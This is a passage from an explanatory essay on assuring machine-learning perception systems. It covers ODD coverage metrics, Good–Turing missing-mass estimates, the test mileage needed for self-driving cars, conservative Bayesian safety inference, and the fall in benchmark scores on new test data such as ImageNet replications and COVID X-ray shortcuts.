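The carmaker's 100,000 images can show less than a tenth of the full combinations. Pairs of conditions are much easier to cover, because each image shows 45 pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which nine of the 34 valid test cases are enough to cover every valid pair.

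Pairwise coverage is enough only if every failure depends on at most two parameters and a single test reveals it. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most failures in ordinary software depend on one or two parameters, such as an altitude of zero together with a volume below 2.2, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. Because many failures still depend on more than two, NIST recommends testing combinations of four to six. The carmaker would then have to cover 53,760 four-way combinations, or 860,160 six-way ones.

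The second assumption is doubtful for a learned detector. A conventional program with a fault at zero altitude will usually fail every time the conditions recur, but a detector might miss one in ten people at dusk in the rain. A single image of a person in those conditions would then have a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and the engineers would need 29 independent images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

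Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA's guidance for aviation anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters. They set a stricter standard, requiring every full combination of parameter values, and applied it to 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters for the climb-or-descend system. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, the pilot's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations. The data contained 6,455 of them, or 3.36%, with an average of about 300 rows each.

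Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. The other aircraft always flew level in these simulations, and the pilot's own aircraft could climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. A near-collision means a difference in altitude of under 100 feet. With ten seconds left, aircraft more than about 633 feet apart in altitude can't get that close, so those cases don't need testing. They also removed every encounter in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data contained 2,001, or 2.62%. They had expected a low figure because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new simulations.

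Stefani and colleagues maintain that these exclusions remove nothing relevant to safety. That is reasonable for the first exclusion but not for the second. An aircraft that is below the intruder and descending is safe only while it keeps descending. If the network wrongly advised a climb with 30 seconds left, the pilot could fly into the intruder's path, and testing should find mistakes like that.

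Coverage is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it, because a single row of data marks a combination as covered even if the system gave the wrong advice there.

### Fitting a dataset to an ODD, or an ODD to a dataset

Engineers can also use the ODD to plan a dataset before they collect it. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) did this for a camera that finds the runway while an aircraft is landing. They described the aircraft's approach with six parameters: the distance to the aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), the vertical and sideways angles of the path, and the three angles that give the aircraft's orientation. Engineers can use these to work out where a runway should appear in the image and what shape it should have. The team sampled positions at random within these limits, generated the views with Google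 Earth Studio, and added labelled frames from real landing videos.

Plots showed that the training positions spanned the whole approach, but that few images had a runway filling much of the frame, as it does just before landing. Cappi and colleagues wanted to investigate this shortage further. Their check of representativeness was weaker because it compared the training set with a test set that they assumed was faithful to the ODD. Most of the images in both sets came from the same generator, so both could lack the same conditions, and the comparison would not reveal this.

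They also restricted the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and the time of day. Narrowing an ODD openly is better than claiming to cover conditions that nobody has tested. But the restriction made the dataset more complete relative to the ODD without adding any images, and it protects passengers only if something switches the system off in bad weather or at night.

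Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and derive the ODD from the data. They treat each recorded state, such as a particular altitude and speed, as a point that lends support to similar states. The support is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If two recorded states lend a new one support of 0.6 and 0.5, and the others are too far away to matter, its total score is

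1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The new state belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which Christensen and colleagues set so that about 10% of held-out recorded states would fall outside. Developers can also supply states that must stay outside, and the method then shrinks the support around them.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs they already knew. Over 99% of the states it accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid states for the system that advises climbing or descending, and 46% for the one that advises turning, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either ODD. The method was much better at excluding holes in an ODD than a simple shape drawn around all the data. When they cut a forbidden region out of the first system's ODD, the simple shape accepted 54.7% of test points from that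 region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they gave it examples of forbidden states.

An ODD derived from a dataset can't show that the dataset is complete, because the data largely determine what the ODD includes. Christensen and colleagues warn that such an ODD leaves out valid conditions that are absent from the recordings and includes unsafe ones that are present. If the carmaker's crew often drove too fast past parked vans, the ODD would include doing so. The method is more useful alongside an ODD written by experts, because the conditions that appear in the experts' ODD but not in the derived one are those the crew has not recorded.

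### Checking the list against the data

Developers can also use the recorded data to check the list itself. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes two types of measure. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover. The second checks the list by measuring how much of the recorded driving its scenarios cover.

For the first type, they sort driving into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". Let N be the number of recorded scenarios with a given category and tag, and n the number the engineers want. Coverage is

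sum of min(n, N) over all pairings / (n × number of pairings)

Extra examples of a common pairing therefore can't make up for missing examples of a rare one. De Gelder and colleagues applied this measure to drone footage of German motorways, with over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 pairings appeared at least 12 times, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. Their counts give 96.6% for n = 100, even though some pairings that involve changing lanes appeared fewer than 20 times. The 100% score was also partly due to the choice of tags. The only vehicle tags were for cars and trucks, the two types in the footage, so a lack of motorcycles could not lower the score.

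The second type of measure can reveal a gap in the list. The ten categories described only about 75% of the moments in the footage. In the rest, the car had no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" raised the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues also counted which nearby vehicles played a main part in a scenario. Among vehicles ahead in the same lane, the list covered all those within 10 metres but missed some at 15 metres, which were two places ahead in traffic jams.

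The carmaker could do the same with its crossing videos. If its list contains adults, children and cyclists, a program could pick out every moving figure that fits none of these categories, and a reviewer might find a wheelchair user among them. This works only if the crew filmed a wheelchair user and the program doesn't label her as a cyclist. It also fails if the categories are too broad. De Gelder and colleagues point out that "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would together cover every moment but give very little information about it.

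In *What Did I Learn?* (2025), Braat, Buermann and colleagues adapted the first measure to training data, so that a car can detect scenes that were rare in that data. They searched driving data from Boston and Singapore for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing, and counted how often each set of patterns occurred together. Scenes that match no pattern get the label "unknown". But driving on a straight road is one of the nine patterns, so a scene with a horse on a straight road would not get that label.

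EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which methods of this kind work in practice. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP final report* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, from the design of the ODD to the development process. The consortium tested academic methods and commercial tools on tables, images and speech. No method could isolate the effect of even some of these factors. The results were "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis, and the speech tests gave nothing helpful. The consortium still found the methods useful for organising an assessment and dismissed few of them. It recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model's behaviour to find what the data lack.

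### Conditions that nobody listed

A coverage score counts only the parameters and values that somebody listed. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pairwise coverage for a set of railway images and found 712 of the 714 possible pairs of values, or 99.71%. The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the model's score for marking out the track and its surroundings fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

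The carmaker's score could be just as misleading. Suppose the carmaker's images include all 720 pairs, but the list has no parameter for mobility aids. The engineers then add one with the values "none", "wheelchair", "walking frame" and "crutches", which creates 160 new pairs, for a total of 880. If everyone in the images walks unaided, the dataset has only 40 of the new pairs, and its coverage drops from 100% to 86% although no image has changed.

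Coverage can still help engineers find difficult cases if the list contains the right parameters. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four parameters: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, the image's average brightness, and its position in another network's learned map of the images. An image counted as uncovered if any two of its values never appeared together in an upright image. At 45 degrees of rotation, the network recognised 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones.

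Cody and colleagues overstate this result when they present it as a clear refutation of critics who say that coverage has nothing to do with errors. In early experiments without the learned map, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because a digit's loops and brightness hardly change when it is rotated. Even with the map, 68% of the images rotated by 90 degrees counted as covered, and the network recognised only 21% of those.

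A well-known medical example of an unlisted condition is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. This was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without, so the model did better on patients whose doctors had already found the problem. The overall score hid this difference, and the dataset had labels for diseases but not for drains.

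Developers can look for missing conditions in three ways. Experts can write a fuller list of conditions in advance, reviewers can look for patterns in the model's errors, or a program can group similar images and compare error rates between groups. To write a fuller list, a carmaker can consult wheelchair users and accident records. Both may describe situations that its own crew never filmed. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) includes accident records among the sources that researchers use.

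Examining errors works less well for small groups. Suppose the detector fails on 200 of the 20,000 test images, including 10 of the 20 that show a wheelchair user. It fails on half of the wheelchair images, but a reviewer who looks at 50 of the failures will probably see only two or three of those images and may not notice a pattern.

A program can search the whole test set by grouping images automatically. If engineers choose the features it uses, it has the same weakness as a list, because its coverage depends on those features being complete, as the 2021 review notes. Newer methods use features that a network has learned. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a network trained on images and their captions to place similar images close together, then searches for clusters with similar errors. In tests, it found 36% of 1,235 groups that the researchers already knew about,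 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Grouping data by learned features can also fail to reveal missing conditions. Stefani and colleagues warn that a network may represent quite different inputs in nearly the same way. If it represents wheelchairs much like bicycles, the wheelchairs won't form a separate cluster. If the annotators and the detector both missed people behind glass, the program also has no errors to group. And a program can't find a cluster of wheelchair users in a dataset that doesn't include any.

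### Can simulated data fill the gaps?

Once engineers know that a combination is missing, simulation is an attractive way to supply it. Nobody has to put a child behind a van in the path of a real car, and the program that draws the scene already contains everyone's position. Cappi and colleagues got the positions of each runway's corners this way, which made labelling much cheaper and the positions very precise.

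Artificial images can make a model better at handling real ones. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) took about 25,000 street scenes from a computer game. A model trained on these scenes and a third of a real street dataset did better than one trained on the whole real dataset. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reported that adding driving videos made by a generative model to real data improved the detection of lanes and objects.

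Artificial images have to meet a higher standard for testing than for training, because a test on real images will show whether slightly wrong training images helped anyway, while wrong test images put the score in doubt. Sahu and Carlan also tested a model that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of them on ordinary images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. On images synthesised to produce patterns of activity in the network that ordinary images had not produced, it missed 98.33%. The snow result is a good reason to film real snow, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model would fail in it. It is unclear whether a camera would ever record anything similar to the last set. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic test data can replace real data.

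Developers can measure the gap between simulated and real images by comparing their properties. Cappi and colleagues found that runways tended to lie a little further down and to the right in their real images than in their synthetic ones, apparently because of where people had mounted cameras in the cockpit. Parts of the cockpit could also hide a corner of a real runway, which never happened in the synthetic images. This comparison covers only properties that somebody thought to measure. Cappi and colleagues left for future work the broader question of whether the synthetic images were realistic enough.

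Engineers can also compare the detector's results on real and simulated versions of the same scenes. Suppose the carmaker films 500 crossings on a test track and recreates each one in its simulator. The detector misses the pedestrian in 25 of the real scenes and 20 of the simulated ones. The miss rates, 5% and 4%, are close, but they don't show whether the detector fails in the same scenes. If only two scenes are on both lists, the simulator predicted just 8% of the real failures, and engineers who used it to find dangerous crossings would mostly examine the wrong ones. The comparison also requires real scenes, so it can't directly validate the simulator for conditions the carmaker can't film.

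A simulator can produce only the variation that its makers built into it. In the aircraft simulations that Stefani and colleagues used, the other aircraft never climbed or descended, and more runs with the same settings would not have changed that. They therefore gave the other aircraft's vertical speed, one of the system's inputs, a single bin instead of 32. Using all 32 would have raised the number of bin combinations to 6.1 million and lowered the data's coverage from 3.36% to about 0.1%.

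The carmaker could buy a digital model of a woman in a wheelchair and place it at every kind of crossing, in all light and weather conditions. Every pair that includes the value "wheelchair" would then count as covered, even though all the added examples show the same woman in the same chair. The detector might still miss a man in a powered chair with a rain cover.

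## What can be claimed about cases that were never recorded?

However many wheelchairs the carmaker films or simulates, its customers will eventually meet something that isn't in the dataset. Engineers can't list these cases, but they can estimate how often one will turn up. The missing mass is the probability that the next case a car meets is of a kind not in the dataset. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this estimation problem to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre.

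The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds that appear exactly once:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. Suppose the carmaker has 100,000 scenes, each from a separate encounter, and sorts them into kinds such as "adult with a pushchair, at dusk, in rain". If 250 kinds appear only once, the missing mass is about 250/100,000, or 0.25%, which means that about one encounter in 400 will be of a kind that the dataset lacks.

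This works because independent scenes from the same streets could have arrived in any order, so any of them could have been the last. The last scene would have been new if no other scene was of the same kind, which is true of 250 of the 100,000 scenes, or 0.25%. On average, this gives the right answer for a dataset one scene smaller. The error from leaving out that scene is tiny, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of scenes. In simulations with 100 kinds, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely tracked the true missing mass, whether or not the kinds were equally common. With 250 scenes that are the only one of their kind, allowing for chance variation puts the carmaker's true figure at roughly 0.2% to 0.3%.

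The argument fails if the scenes are not independent. If the crew waits at a red light and photographs the same man in a powered chair four times, people like him no longer count as a kind seen only once. The estimate falls, although the crew has met nobody else like him. Staging a second example of every kind of scene recorded only once would bring the estimate to zero without changing the streets. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in which the crew drove, so a crew that films in dry daylight can estimate only how much it has missed in dry daylight.

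### From missing cases to a failure rate

Let pᵢ be how often a seen kind i occurs, rᵢ the detector's failure rate on it, M the missing mass and r\* the highest failure rate that the detector might have on unseen kinds. The total failure rate is then at most

(sum of pᵢ × rᵢ over the seen kinds) + M × r\*

If the detector may fail on every unseen kind, r\* is 1. With M at 0.25%, the carmaker then can't claim a failure rate below 0.25%, even with perfect results on every seen kind. To claim one failure in a million, it would have to show that the detector fails on fewer than one in 2,500 of the unseen cases. A measure of harm must also weight each term by severity.

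It is often too pessimistic to assume that the detector always fails on unseen kinds. It might recognise the man under the rain cover from his head and shoulders. The engineers can check this by holding out 20,000 of the 100,000 scenes at random as test images. These will include about 50 of the 250 single scenes, and the detector will have had no training on those kinds. If it misses ten of the 50, its failure rate on new kinds is about 20%, and unseen kinds add about 0.05% to the total failure rate. If it misses none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on new kinds, and 6% of 0.25% is 0.015%, the same bound as for 20,000 random test images without a miss.

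The two bounds agree because a random test already contains unfamiliar kinds of cases in the right proportion. Many tests are not random. Engineers may choose scenes to cover a list, stage them on a track, or study the failures, retrain the detector and test it again on the same images. Good results on such tests mainly show that the detector can handle familiar kinds, and the missing mass indicates how much of the claim depends on unfamiliar ones.

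### Finer categories, more missing cases

The estimate of the missing mass depends on how finely the carmaker divides scenes into kinds. If it distinguishes only adults, children and riders, each kind will appear thousands of times and the estimate will be zero. If it also records the colour of every coat and the position of every cloud, no two scenes will match and the estimate will be 100%.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect with data from motion sensors worn by two people. They use a broader measure, the total probability of all kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They divided the same 1,533 recordings into 14 kinds by activity alone, 44 after adding the tilt of the sensor and 78 after adding the intensity of movement. The measure rose as the categories became finer.

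Pal and colleagues divided another set of motion data into still finer categories, and about 95% of it fell into categories with fewer than five examples. So did about 95% of the 275 hospital admissions they sorted by diagnosis code. They take this match as evidence that such gaps are a general property of deployed machine learning. But they chose how finely to divide both datasets, and different choices would have given different percentages. Their published curves also use each category's share of the sample as its probability. This gives absent categories a probability of zero, so the curves omit the cases that the Good–Turing estimate is meant to count.

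A missing mass of 0.25% therefore means little unless the carmaker also publishes its categories. Ideally, a category should group scenes on which the detector fails about equally often. "Rider" is too broad if the detector recognises cyclists but misses wheelchair users. Splitting a category by coat colour is unnecessary if colour makes no difference to the detector. But engineers often discover only after a failure which differences matter, as with the chest drains in the X-ray dataset. As Pal and colleagues point out, coarse categories give only a lower bound on the gaps that finer ones would reveal. The carmaker could report the missing mass at several levels of detail and explain why it thinks differences below the finest level are harmless.

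### A short list of hazards and a long one

Rare cases can matter a great deal if there are enough of them. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever they find.

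| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear in the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the repairs | Unlimited, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs make the car only 1% safer. Each remaining hazard is so rare that most drivers will never encounter it, but together these hazards account for nearly all the danger.

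Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell whether they face the short list of surprises or the long one. With the short list, almost no kind of surprise would appear only once in the test. With the long list, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds that appeared only once, so about 99% of future surprises would be of kinds the developers had not seen. A company that sorts its failures by cause could check this in an afternoon. Koopman's talk doesn't include such a count, and one of its slides has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution".

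The example also assumes that each repair removes only one hazard. If each also removed 49 similar hazards, the thousand repairs would halve the danger. Repairs can also fail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train driverless taxis to stop for school buses. He adds that many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a road worker holding one up, but the car should wait for the worker to turn the sign round.

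Koopman's argument is persuasive about repairs, but his later definition of an edge case is too broad to test. He says that whenever a car without an equipment fault makes a mistake, it has by definition encountered something under-represented in its training data. This implies that such a car can't make mistakes on scenes common in that data, but a consistently wrong label can cause them.

A long list of hazards makes a car hard to improve, but it doesn't make its overall failure rate harder to measure. In both worlds, the developers see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. The missing kinds of hazard can also matter less if the car detects that it can't interpret a situation and slows down or requests help from a person, which lowers r\* in the risk formula without changing M. Koopman thinks driverless taxis currently need such remote help in general use, but he warns that learned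 systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and may not request it.

### How many miles does it take?

A company can avoid categories altogether by driving in real traffic and counting crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles this would take for self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. A fleet that is actually 20% safer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at the same level of confidence. If 100 cars drove day and night at 25 miles an hour, they would take 12.5 years to cover the shorter distance and about 500 years to cover the longer one. Kalra and Paddock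 concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving before putting the cars on sale.

Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown far beyond their hypothetical 100 cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By the end of June 2026, Waymo reported 271.3 million. The 100-car fleet would have taken over six years to drive the miles Waymo added in those nine months.

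Waymo compares all its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about three of these serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

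An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers overall. Across about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and a different kind of crash.

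Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison, and Waymo doesn't publish one. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But their estimate of 11 billion miles was so high mainly because they assumed a small improvement. By an exact version of their calculation, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need only about 580 million miles. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that in less than two years.

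Like any sample of real journeys, the crash record covers only the places and conditions in which the taxis drove. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only roads the company has already mapped. A low crash rate in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive in a Chicago blizzard.

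### When the software or the streets change

Counting miles also assumes that the car stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list reply to a question about Kalra and Paddock's work, Koopman (2025) wrote that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with 0.60 injury crashes per million miles, and a new software release then drives ten million miles with 1.80 per million. The combined rate is 0.65, only slightly worse than before, even though the new release's rate is three times the old one. If the company counts only the new release, it has too few miles for a useful estimate of the death rate. Even with no deaths in those ten million miles, the company could only conclude that the rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is about 27 times the human rate.

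Waymo combines data from different releases. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely combine data from different manufacturers when they study features such as automatic braking. Combining the data is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it doesn't show whether the next release is safe. Waymo says it determines that with tests before each release.

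Changes on the street also affect the missing mass. Images from before electric scooters became common contain no scooters, so scooters add nothing to f₁. The estimate can account for kinds the crew happened to miss, but not for kinds that arrived later.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Before companies road-test a self-driving car, they inspect its design, run simulations and check its emergency systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with road miles. Engineers first state a prior, which is how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and then update it with the test results. But few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusions are very sensitive to the details people make up to complete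 the prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs fewer prior assumptions. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only a confidence θ that the car's failure rate meets an ambitious goal ε, and a minimum failure rate that no car could beat, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the failure rate is below the required limit p.

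For a test without failures, the worst prior is simple. It puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest failure rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of passing the test. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take the human death rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as ε. For a final confidence of 95%, the formula gives:

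| Confidence before the road test (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore replace about three-quarters of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the two confidence figures mean different things. Kalra and Paddock's figure describes how rarely a car at the limit would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this particular car.

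If somebody dies, the method requires many more miles than the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues suggest a floor on the death rate of about one death in 10¹⁵ miles. With that floor, θ at 90% and one death, the formula requires about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the classical calculation. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the floor, where even one death is almost impossible, so a single death counts heavily against the car. Engineers who could justify a more realistic floor would need fewer miles.

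The calculation assumes that every mile has the same chance of failure, independent of the other miles. Zhao and colleagues accept that this may not hold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that all the miles must come from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple emergency system, built without machine learning, might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts change. They also extend the method to two failure rates, one before and one after a change. If engineers can justify a belief about how the two rates are related, for example because the car has moved to easier roads, some of the earlier miles still count as evidence.

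The greatest difficulty is justifying θ. Zhao and colleagues propose looking at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved sound. Nuclear protection systems, for which engineers developed earlier versions of the method, are a better source of such records than pedestrian detectors. If the carmaker bases its 90% on its own test images and simulations, and these contain no wheelchair users, the 90% is too high for streets where wheelchair users cross. The method doesn't correct this error, because it takes θ as given and is conservative only about what θ leaves open.

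## How well do test results carry over to real use?

If the carmaker starts road testing 90% confident in its detector, most of that confidence comes from scores on the company's own images. Such scores have sometimes fallen sharply when the same model was tested on new data, even data collected in the same way as the original.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet test pictures for nearly a decade, and many suspected that they had tuned the models to those pictures. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from Flickr, as the original test had, and from a similar period. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture,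 and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then chose pictures so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. Tuning is an unlikely cause. If it were to blame, the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures, but each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The old test was therefore a good guide to which model was better, but it overstated how often a model would be right on new pictures. The carmaker needs a reliable estimate of that accuracy for its assurance case.

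Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, so they made two more test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

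The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so the differences came from which pictures they kept. Engineers make a similar selection when they drop hard images during cleaning.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the accuracy drop on the set that was supposed to match to the matching itself. Ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture. Suppose the Flickr pool has 900 unclear pictures that half of all people would select and 100 clear ones that 90% would select. About 40 of the unclear pictures and 19 of the clear ones will get exactly eight votes out of ten. If the original test has the opposite mix, 100 unclear and 900 clear, about four unclear pictures and 174 clear ones will get eight votes. Matching the pictures that got eight votes therefore replaces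 mostly clear pictures with mostly unclear ones.

When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point loss of accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the loss grew from 12 points to 14, as they would expect if their explanation were right.

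In a later study, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the drop comes largely from how the test is scored. Many photographs show several objects, but the test accepts only one label. Under this scoring, the 315 models they tested dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted, 78 of the models lost less than one point, though others still lost up to 11.

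That conclusion seems too strong, because the lists of valid labels for the two test sets came from different annotation projects. In these lists, 48% of the new pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the old ones. An earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each set, which the paper cites, put the figures much closer together, at 34.4% and 30.0%. If the annotators of the new set were more generous in accepting labels, more of the models' possible answers counted as correct on that set.

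The drop still matters, even though the statistical explanation shows why the new pictures were harder. A difference of 4.5 points in the share of people who selected them lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, and models lost 3 to 15 points on it, while people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old.

Newer models lose less accuracy on the new pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the image model of that name scores 88.4% on the original pictures and 81.4% on the new ones. SigLIP 2, another recent model, scores 89.1% and 81.6%. Extending the straight line that fitted the 2019 models would predict 78% to 79% on the new pictures, so the recent models seem to have improved somewhat more than their scores on the original pictures suggest.

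### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A test set taken from the same source as the training data can also hide a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not reliably elsewhere. In 2020, many research groups trained models to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease.

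DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design. Their positive images came from 408 X-rays collected from websites and scientific papers, and their negative ones from 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The models did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost as much. The loss persisted when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so the difficulty of seeing the disease in the Spanish X-rays does not fully explain it.

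The researchers then looked for the cues the model was using. X-rays usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log odds) and cut the odds for the positive image by a factor of nearly 300. Hardly any of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had a larger effect. Because this test used a single pair of images, it shows how strongly the model could react to a marker, but not how often markers decided its answer. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

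Testing at another hospital doesn't reliably expose shortcuts. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both the American-based and the Spanish data, so relying on position could raise a model's score in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the models' performance. This follows if half the performance was lost and shortcuts explain any of the rest, but they did not measure how much of the rest shortcuts explain.

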